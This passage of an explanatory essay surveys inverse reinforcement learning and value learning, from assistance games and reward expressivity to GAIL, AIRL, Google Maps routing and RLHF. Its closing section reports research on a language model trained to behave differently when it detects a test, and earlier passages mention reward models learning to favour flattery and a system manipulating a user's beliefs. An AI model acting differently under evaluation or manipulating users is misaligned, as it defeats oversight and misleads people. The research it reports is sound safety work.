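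Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the machine could form a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. The results on IRL suggest that it could. Behaviour can't rule out bad combinations of planner and reward, so observing more behaviour won't correct a prior that favours one of them. Russell's 99.9% figure also assumes that the hard part is solved, since a reward numerically close to the true one can still lead to a very different plan.

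His first reply is stronger for machines that still have a lot to learn, because they have good reason to ask before they act. This could make early systems safer. But uncertainty can't replace a good prior, and it doesn't guarantee that people will always be able to switch the machine off.

### Assistance in Minecraft

Yudkowsky's other complaint was that nobody knew how to give modern AI systems this kind of uncertainty, because they are neural networks that learn by trial and error. Russell thought this was true only of systems based purely on deep learning. He pointed out that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, also uses old-fashioned search.

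*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) extended AlphaZero to play an assistance game. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each block can be one of ten types, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 goals. Both players gain 1 point for every correct change to a block and lose 1 for every incorrect one.

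The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant's reward was very noisy, partly because it also depended on the person's actions. Early in training, the assistant's own changes mostly lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

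AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts four things: which actions are promising, how much reward to expect, which block probably belongs in each place, and what the person will probably do next. A tree search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing an action. The network then learns to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the correct block for each place, and what the person actually did.

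Training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared several models with their play. Models that planned for reward, including one close to softmax-rational, built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Behavioural cloning predicted actions well but built too slowly, because its errors compounded. The best simulated player combined cloning with search and finished 91% of the house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people.

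The table shows results on houses the assistants had not seen in training. "Player's actions" counts the blocks the simulated player placed or broke.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Cloning only | Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| Cloning only | AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
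| Cloning and search | None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Cloning and search | Trained to predict the player's next action | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Cloning and search | The same, then trained to copy a human assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| Cloning and search | AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the copying assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of its behaviors impressed them, especially how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

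The comparison is a little unfair to the assistant trained by copying, which had only nine sessions of a human helper to learn from. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models. They explain that people would have to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

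AssistanceZero shows that a neural network can learn to act well when it doesn't know which of an enormous number of goals a person has. But the researchers knew the right plan for every training house, and they drew the training and test houses from the same collection. The assistant's prior was therefore about right, and Carey and Yudkowsky say designers can't count on that with human values.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same with conversations. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adopts part of this idea by using a language model as the simulated user. Its assistant asks a question when the answer is likely to be worth the user's trouble, as the dinner robot did when it asked the walker about the café.

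## Can a reward function represent human values at all?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a person has a fixed reward function, however hard it is to find. Even in the assistance game, the person has such a function, which she knows and the machine doesn't. The boldest version of this assumption is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Critics doubt this for several reasons.

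### Goals that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a person who has a task in mind and can instruct a learning machine only through a reward function. They prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function defined on states and actions.

One example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Suppose the walker now eats out twice a day and wants variety. She likes having noodles for lunch and going to the café for dinner just as much as the reverse.

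| Lunch, then dinner | Total reward | Does she want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noodles, café | N₁ + C₂ | Yes |
| Café, noodles | C₁ + N₂ | Yes |
| Noodles, noodles | N₁ + N₂ | No |
| Café, café | C₁ + C₂ | No |

The first two totals have the same sum as the last two, so the varied days can't both score higher than the repetitive ones, whatever the four numbers are.

The obvious fix is to include her lunch in the state and reward her at dinner for eating something different. This works here, but some goals, such as keeping a promise, require a much longer memory. With two choices at each meal, a week of lunches and dinners already has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible histories. Abel and colleagues doubt that a machine could learn a reward defined on whole histories, because the number of histories grows so fast.

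They also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function, so the problem also arises outside contrived cases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found similar limits for risk. A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a curve on which each extra unit of the total is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate proved that no reward function can reproduce such a curve for every possible sequence of events, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Roughly, this is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the person has already gained, which a reward for the present state and action doesn't reflect.

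Instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start", are also difficult to express as a reward function. In a known environment, a programmer could list and penalise every state with no way back, but the list may be wrong as soon as the environment changes.

Some of these limits are less damaging than they sound, because researchers have built special algorithms for many of the tasks a single reward can't express, including risk-averse ones. A weaker reply, which Skalse and Abate note, is that a reward can always make one fixed policy optimal by giving 1 for the policy's own action in each state and 0 for any other. But that is the greedy explanation of the walker from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it adds nothing to a record of her behaviour.

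Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to represent them:

1. She can compare any two prospects, even if only to say that they are equally good.
2. Her preferences don't run in circles.
3. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a chance of the apple to the same chance of the banana, when the alternative is the same.
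4. For any good, middling and bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
5. What has just happened can weaken her preference between two futures but can't reverse it.

The first four conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. Under them, every whole history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the change in utility it brings. The fifth condition allows that reward to depend only on the latest step. The walker's preferences violate it, because eating noodles at lunch reverses her preference at dinner.

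A richer description of the state can often restore the fifth condition but not the first. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither is better without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better option, but she may still think neither is better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't encode goals that are incomparable in this way. A machine that fits a reward function to her choices will therefore assign an exchange rate between freedom and money even if she has none.

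### Which Bob should the machine serve?

People's preferences also change, and a machine can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind the person might be in. The machine's actions can move the person from one state to another.

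In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, and each showing is worth −100 to him. The first showing makes him a believer, and each later one is worth 100 to him. After ten showings, the original Bob would put the total at −1,000, and the final Bob would put it at 1,000. If each showing counts as Bob felt about it at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If showing him nothing is worth 0, a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him.

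The original Bob may seem the obvious one to decide in this case, but many people would side with the later Bob if the system instead offered piano lessons, which he dreads at first and then comes to love. The numbers could be identical in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that which reward function should count sometimes can't be determined from the mathematics of a situation. Adding Bob's state of mind to the description of the world doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide which Bob's judgement the machine should maximise.

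They compared eight answers:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the machine for making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Does so even more, since her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Can lock in her present views, or make her miserable later |
| The person she would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping her to develop further |
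| The person at each moment, if the machine leaves her development unchanged | May allow the machine to do very little |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the machine less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One chosen version of her, such as a better-informed one | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version she might become, all of whom must find the machine no worse than its absence | May allow only doing nothing |

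The third answer can fail when people are wrong about what they would enjoy. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

IRL can partly handle cases where someone's choices change only because she is finding out what she likes, as with the film subscriber who settles on thrillers. Her underlying tastes are stable, so the machine can aim to satisfy those. This doesn't help with Bob, because neither version of him is simply better informed about his own tastes. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That is a reason to hope for good assistants, but it means abandoning the idea that they would maximise a single correct reward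 function.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Some critics think preferences are the wrong target even if they never change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people build their preferences out of values and reasons. A preference only ranks two options. It leaves out the reason for the ranking, and that reason matters when a new option appears. Suppose two people always choose the vegetarian café, one because she objects to killing animals and the other because it is cheap. If a cheap steakhouse opens next door, only the second might start eating there.

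An IRL researcher could handle the steakhouse example by treating price and meat as two features for the reward function to weigh. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that many values are not features a machine can directly measure. To judge whether an act was helpful, for instance, a machine must infer what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made that easier. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. They doubt that choices alone would reveal all this, and suggest that language models could supply much of the meaning of words like "helpful".

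Russell's definition of a preference partly avoids the criticism, because a person's choice between detailed films of two possible lives would reflect all her reasons. But nobody can watch such films, so a machine has to extrapolate from the few choices she does make, which requires knowing why she made them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant:

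- does not assume that it knows what the person wants, or that her wishes in one setting carry over to another;
- helps her to understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best;
- respects her values, which may take priority over a passing request, and lets them develop without manipulating them;
- refuses to harm other people for her.

This handles Bob's case better than any single reward function does, because a norm against manipulation can rule out converting him without first settling which version of Bob is right. Someone still has to define manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues found hard. A good assistant also still has to infer what its user wants, so IRL or something like it could remain as one component, with the norms governing how the assistant uses the result.

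The critics accept reward functions for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how they would trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so scoring the options on a single scale does little harm.

### When people disagree

A machine that serves many people has to combine what it learns about each of them. The usual argument for adding up their rewards comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem applies when people share the same beliefs, their preferences and the machine's all satisfy the conditions for expected utility, and the machine prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does. The machine must then be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities.

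Neither the theorem nor IRL supplies the weights. Suppose two friends are choosing an outing. Ann picks the park over the pool 88% of the time, and Ben picks the pool 73% of the time. If both are softmax-rational with β = 1, the difference is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben, so the park has the higher total utility. But if Ann chooses more carefully, with a β of 4, the difference is worth only 0.5 to her, and the pool has the higher total. We can't tell from their choices whether Ann cares more about the outing or makes fewer mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if a machine could measure how much each of them cares, counting one person's gain against another's loss would still need a moral justification.

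A single reward function is also a poor way to express fairness. Suppose a machine can give 1 unit of reward to either Ann or Ben at each step, and its goal is to make the worse-off person as well off as possible. It should alternate between them, so the right action depends on who has received more so far. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward on states and actions can combine several objectives only by giving each a fixed weight, a result they compare to Harsanyi's.

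Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect any company or government to build a machine that serves everyone impartially, and dangerous to give one machine so much power. They propose that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate its norms. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over a story-writing program that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy the program. Agreeing on a few rules seems easier than agreeing on a scale that ranks every outcome. People who can't agree could each run a separate system, but this works only if the systems do little harm to anyone else.

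### Learning each person's weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer a few named values and the weight each agent gives them. Disagreement would be easier to discuss if a machine could show what people disagree about.

The method first trains a neural network to learn what each value means in a particular setting, using pairs of action sequences labelled with how much better one serves that value than the other. All the agents share these meanings. Maximum entropy IRL then infers from each agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value.

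In their illustration, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. She takes the motorway, although it is less efficient and she cares more about efficiency.

The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism, which includes avoiding reckless risks, against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible whatever the consequences. The method recovered the weights that six kinds of firefighter gave to these values to within 0.002.

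The second used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai, and drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned models chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties. The weights were less accurate, as these four of the ten drivers show.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Comparisons between random routes predicted correctly |
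|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The second driver does not care about sustainability, but the method gives it a weight of 0.15. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights on speed and sustainability explain the same routes. The toll road example had the same problem, but it matters more here because the purpose is to identify what someone values. The weights could predict this driver's routes well and still wrongly imply that she cares about the environment.

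The tests also favoured the method. The simulated agents chose by adding up weighted values, as the method assumes, and the researchers gave the algorithm the agents' exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of shared meanings may fail in a multicultural society, where people may disagree about what fairness is as well as how much it matters. They have not yet tried the method on real data about sequences of decisions. The method also does not combine the agents' weights, so it could inform a negotiation but not replace one.

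### A tool for modelling people

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hope that a model that adds up weighted values can represent the results of human deliberation accurately enough for a machine to use. They don't claim that people reason this way. The most general defence of reward functions is that they are a modelling tool and need not be a theory of the mind or of ethics. Abel and colleagues similarly treat a reward as a way for Alice to convey a task, not as the task itself. The Pittsburgh taxi study predicted drivers' routes quite well without establishing what the drivers valued.

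Even critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the appeal of reward functions. They note that a complete list of someone's preferences between possible futures would be impossibly long and would give little guidance about a choice that wasn't on it. A reward function is compact and applies to new cases, and they think any practical replacement must be compact too.

The defence works well for narrow value learning, where people can correct mistakes as they go, but much less well for ambitious value learning. Skalse and Abate leave open how much people could lose if a machine pursued the nearest reward it could find in place of a goal that no reward can express. A better approximation would not help in Bob's case, because his two reward functions could both be exactly right.

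## How has the method been scaled up, and what does it do in language models?

A reward function can be good enough to teach a robot to stack dishes even if it poorly describes everything a person values. Until the mid-2010s, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was impractical for most such tasks because someone had to choose the features by hand and the computer had to plan again every time it adjusted the reward. Neural networks removed much of the need to choose features by hand, and learning from samples removed much of the repeated planning.

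### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that scores a robot's raw measurements. It kept the maximum entropy model, which needs Z, the sum of the exponentials of reward over every possible path. A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, so the method estimates Z from a sample of them. Each sampled path contributes the exponential of its reward, divided by the probability of drawing that path.

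The driver's commute shows why the choice of sample matters. The toll road has a reward of 1.10 and the free road 0, so the exponentials are 3 and 1, and Z is 4. If the computer draws the two roads equally often, it gets 3/0.5 = 6 from the toll road and 1/0.5 = 2 from the free road. These average 4, but a small sample could be well off. If it draws the toll road three-quarters of the time, as the driver does, it gets 3/0.75 = 4 from the toll road and 1/0.25 = 4 from the free road, so every draw gives the right answer.

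The best sample therefore comes from a softmax-rational agent pursuing the current reward. Finn and colleagues work towards such an agent gradually. The robot practises, the computer uses the attempts to update the reward, and the robot then improves its policy a little under the new reward, so the computer never has to solve the whole planning problem for any one reward.

Researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2 research robot, after people had led its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. One task was to put a plate in a rack. When the researchers wrote the reward for this task by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. It succeeded every time with guided cost learning and never with an earlier sampling method.

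Pouring almonds into a cup was harder. When the cup was in a new place, the robot succeeded 85% of the time if it kept adjusting the reward while it practised, but only 34% if it trained on the reward it had already learned. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that for complex skills the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. They note that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That works for pouring almonds, but it gives up the main reason for learning a reward.

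### A contest between two networks

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward when the goal is only to imitate. They proved that if the reward in IRL is unrestricted, a learner trained on the recovered reward takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator. Their method, GAIL, trains the learner to match these frequencies directly. It borrows a technique from image generation, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

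In GAIL, the second network is a discriminator that tries to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's:

1. The learner acts, and the computer records what it does in each state.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and the demonstrations together. For each state and action, it estimates the probability D that the demonstrator produced them.
3. The learner receives more reward where D is high, and improves its policy slightly.
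4. The loop repeats until the discriminator can only guess.

Ho and Ermon tried this on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. With a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving an arm to reach a target. GAIL also needs a great deal of practice, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

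GAIL's other drawback is that it leaves no usable reward at the end. Suppose the learner starts by picking roads at random, while the driver takes the toll road 75% of the time. The best discriminator gives a toll-road trip a 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60% chance of being hers, and a free-road trip 33%. The learner therefore takes the toll road more often. Once it does so 75% of the time, every trip gets 50%, and the discriminator no longer contains any information about what she wants.

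### Rewards that survive a change

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to keep the reward. It uses the same loop, but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the known probability that the learner takes the action, and f is the network being trained. The formula accounts for this probability, so f remains informative when the learner's behavior matches the demonstrations. For the driver, f settles at ln 0.75 for the toll road and ln 0.25 for the free one. The difference is 1.10, the same figure the observer calculated from her choices.

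This is enough for a single choice but not for a sequence. In general, f converges to the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking each action. For the swimmer, that is the habit reward, and planning with it is the same as copying her. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The h term has the form of potential-based shaping, so it can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. g provably equals the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

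They then tested whether the learned reward still worked when the environment changed. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a small maze after they moved the wall. The agent reached the goal consistently only with the version of AIRL whose reward depended on the state alone. The other methods still favored the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In a harder test, the methods learned from a four-legged "ant" running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it had to find a new way to move.

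| What the researchers transferred to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| Reward from AIRL, depending on state only | 130.3 |
| Reward from an adversarial form of guided cost learning, depending on state only | −43.4 |
| Policy from GAIL | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. With the other methods, it failed to move forwards. This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer where a copied policy can't, though the ant scored less than half its score with the true reward.

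The restriction to states can also lower performance. On Half-Cheetah, a running task that didn't change between training and testing, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. Fu and colleagues trained their demonstrators on the true reward, so these tests don't show how well AIRL would recover the reward of a person who makes systematic mistakes.

### Two hundred million road segments

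The largest published application of IRL addressed the same problem as the Pittsburgh taxi work. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million recorded routes, using the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. According to the paper, Google Maps uses the resulting rewards to answer route requests.

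A reward suits route planning better than a copied policy. A policy for reaching the station is no use to someone going to the airport, so the system would have to learn or compute one for every destination. The reward for a stretch of road stays the same whatever the destination, so Google can calculate it once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request.

The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. To save computation, they also assumed that the traveller considers all routes in a softmax-rational way for the next few steps, then takes the single best route from there. Setting the number of steps to infinity gives maximum entropy IRL, and setting it to one gives the Bayesian version. Using ten steps gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that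 people may plan this way too.

The table gives the share of recorded trips that each system predicted exactly, in nine test cities.

| Reward | Driving | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, neural network plus a separate number for every road segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

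The paper reports relative gains over the hand-tuned system of 15.9% for driving worldwide and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In absolute terms, the share of driving routes predicted exactly rose from about 43% to 50%. The new planning model contributed little to these gains, beating the next best IRL method with the same kind of reward by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

More than half of the gain over the hand-tuned system came from the last row, which has 360 million parameters. These parameters don't always describe what travellers like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system gave that stretch a large positive reward. The routes improved, but the "preference" was a correction to the map, which makes this another case of misspecification.

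The recorded trips also came from people using the app's navigation. Many of them presumably followed the route it suggested, so the data may partly reflect how the old system ranked routes. Barnes and colleagues concede that their system will learn some rewards that do not match what users want. This is a minor fault in a route planner, because a driver who dislikes the suggestion can ignore it.

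### From demonstrations to comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models with a different kind of data, people's choices between pairs of replies. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat RLHF as a form of IRL. They describe writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The transitions are known and deterministic, and only the reward is unknown.

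The mathematics is closely related. If a softmax-rational person with β = 1 writes a reply y to a prompt x, the probability of that reply is

P(y | x) = exp r(x,y) / Σ exp r(x,y′), summed over every possible reply y′.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

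P(A over B | x) = exp r(x,A) / (exp r(x,A) + exp r(x,B)).

This is the softmax formula with two options. If a person prefers A three times in four, the inferred difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, the same as for the driver who took the toll road on three mornings in four.

Replacing demonstrations with comparisons makes the calculation much easier. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and a demonstrator could have written any of them. In a comparison, the observer knows which two options the person had, so he can fit the reward without estimating Z or planning inside the loop.

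Comparing replies is also easier for people than writing them, because someone can recognise a good poem without being able to write one. The model can therefore become better than the people who train it. People can mark replies as bad too, which gives the model examples of what to avoid that a set of good demonstrations doesn't contain.

The reward is still partly ambiguous, because adding the same number to the reward of every reply to a given prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged. The data therefore don't determine whether one prompt is a better situation than another. This is harmless as long as the model doesn't choose its own prompts.

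The harder problem, modeling the planner, now requires a theory of how a person judges text rather than how she pursues her goals over time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that her mistakes are random. If people consistently prefer replies that flatter them, the reward model will treat flattery as something they value, and more comparisons will only reinforce this error.

RLHF is thus IRL applied to one very small decision, a rater's judgement of which of two replies is better. It works with far more complex behaviour than the early algorithms could, but it uses much narrower evidence than Russell had in mind, because the rater's choices reveal little about how she spends her money or her evenings, or about what she would regret.

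### Learning a reward from written examples

Developers also have demonstrations, in the form of good replies to sample prompts. They normally use these for supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. Several groups have asked whether IRL could learn more from the same examples. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) studied scalable IRL methods as an alternative to behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained a discriminator to tell a fine-tuned model's replies from those of the original model, and used its score to pick the best of several replies. They avoided comparing demonstrations directly with the model's own text, because a discriminator might learn to identify a reply's source rather than its quality.

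*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) addresses this risk by limiting the discriminator's inputs. Its method, PARED, reduces each reply to eight numbers that describe its length, its mix of topics, and its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another language model. The discriminator weighs these numbers, their squares and their products, which gives it 44 coefficients that a person can inspect. The reward for a reply is log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the reply is a demonstration. As in GAIL, the language model trains on this reward while the discriminator keeps retraining on the model's latest replies.

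The main experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. A third language model compared each trained version's replies with those of the original.

| Training | Wins against the original model, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
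| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED therefore improved a model that had already copied the same examples, but it did not replace copying. With only 500 demonstrations, it raised the figure from 57.9% to 65.5%. Its lead over DPO is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

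The results also varied between models. With Google's Gemma 3-4B, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, but simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores raised it to 75.9%, so learning how to weigh the features did not help there.

The researchers also tried freezing the discriminator after its first training. Because the demonstrations were longer than the original model's replies, the discriminator had learned to score longer replies higher. Training against it drove the language model's average reply from 574 tokens to 1,480, nearly three times the length of the demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's reply above the expert's in about 92% of pairs, but the model's win rate was only 58.1%.

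Retraining the discriminator kept replies at about 650 tokens. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even when the discriminator was frozen. For PARED without fine-tuning, removing length raised the win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%. The choice of features still mattered a great deal, although using neural networks in IRL was supposed to make it unnecessary.

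Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from other language models, mainly GPT-5.1. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the single judge may have favoured a particular style. Their experiments show that IRL can extract a useful training signal from examples, but they have not yet tested it on examples written by people.

### What is a trained model pursuing?

Researchers can also apply the same methods with the language model as the demonstrator. Developers know what they trained a model on, but not exactly what objective it learned. Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied a maximum-margin form of IRL, derived from Ng and Russell's, to models trained with RLHF. They recovered a reward model that scores text using the language model's internal activity, and then used it to train other models.

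Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a more specific theory of the demonstrator. Psychologists had developed it to explain white lies. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of a cake that deserves one star out of five. You might say that it was "not amazing", which is true but kind. In the theory, a speaker chooses among phrases by the softmax formula, and the value of a phrase is a weighted sum:

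value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

The last term reflects how honest or kind the speaker wants to seem. The researchers gave language models the same kinds of scenes that people had seen, with eight phrases to choose from. They then used Bayes' theorem to infer the weights.

Versions of commercial models that reason before answering put more weight on being informative than on being kind. Instructions to be kind or informative shifted the models' weights in the expected direction, and by more than they shifted people's. The researchers also followed eight open models through preference training, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to affect them more than the feedback or the method did.

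Like all IRL, this kind of audit depends on its theory of how the demonstrator makes choices. A language model may choose "not amazing" for reasons unrelated to sparing anyone's feelings. On answers the researchers had held back, the fitted weights gave about half the error of random weights, which is a real improvement but not a close match. The weights are probably more useful for comparing models or tracking one through training than as a description of any model's preferences.

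### When the model can tell it is being tested

Auditing a model raises a difficulty that rarely arises with bees or taxi drivers, because the model may behave differently when someone is watching. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this into a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
2. The model can respond to signs that it is in a test, such as the wording of the instructions.
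3. At least two sets of aims would lead to the same behaviour in every test and to different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no test of behaviour can distinguish those aims. The third assumption nearly amounts to this conclusion, so the theorem matters only if real models satisfy that assumption. Santos-Grueiro showed that a model can satisfy it by training a small language model to follow one rule when its instructions marked a test and another when they did not.

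A simulation illustrates how large the gap could be. Two agents cross a bridge over lava. One always crosses carefully, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, where the bridge always had guardrails, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In real use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

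This differs from the ambiguities of ordinary IRL, which remain even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Here, an observer who could watch the agent outside the tests would see at once that it behaves differently. But the remedy of watching the agent in more environments doesn't help if it recognises each new one as a test. Santos-Grueiro notes that IRL's identifiability results assume that people behave the same way whether or not anyone is collecting data.

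The paper also shows that the less a model can tell whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If the two are equally common and the model can guess which it is in only 55% of the time, the chance of any particular action can differ between them by at most 10 percentage points. Making tests more realistic is therefore worthwhile even if they are never perfect. Santos-Grueiro argues that going further would require evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

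### Do models already understand human values?

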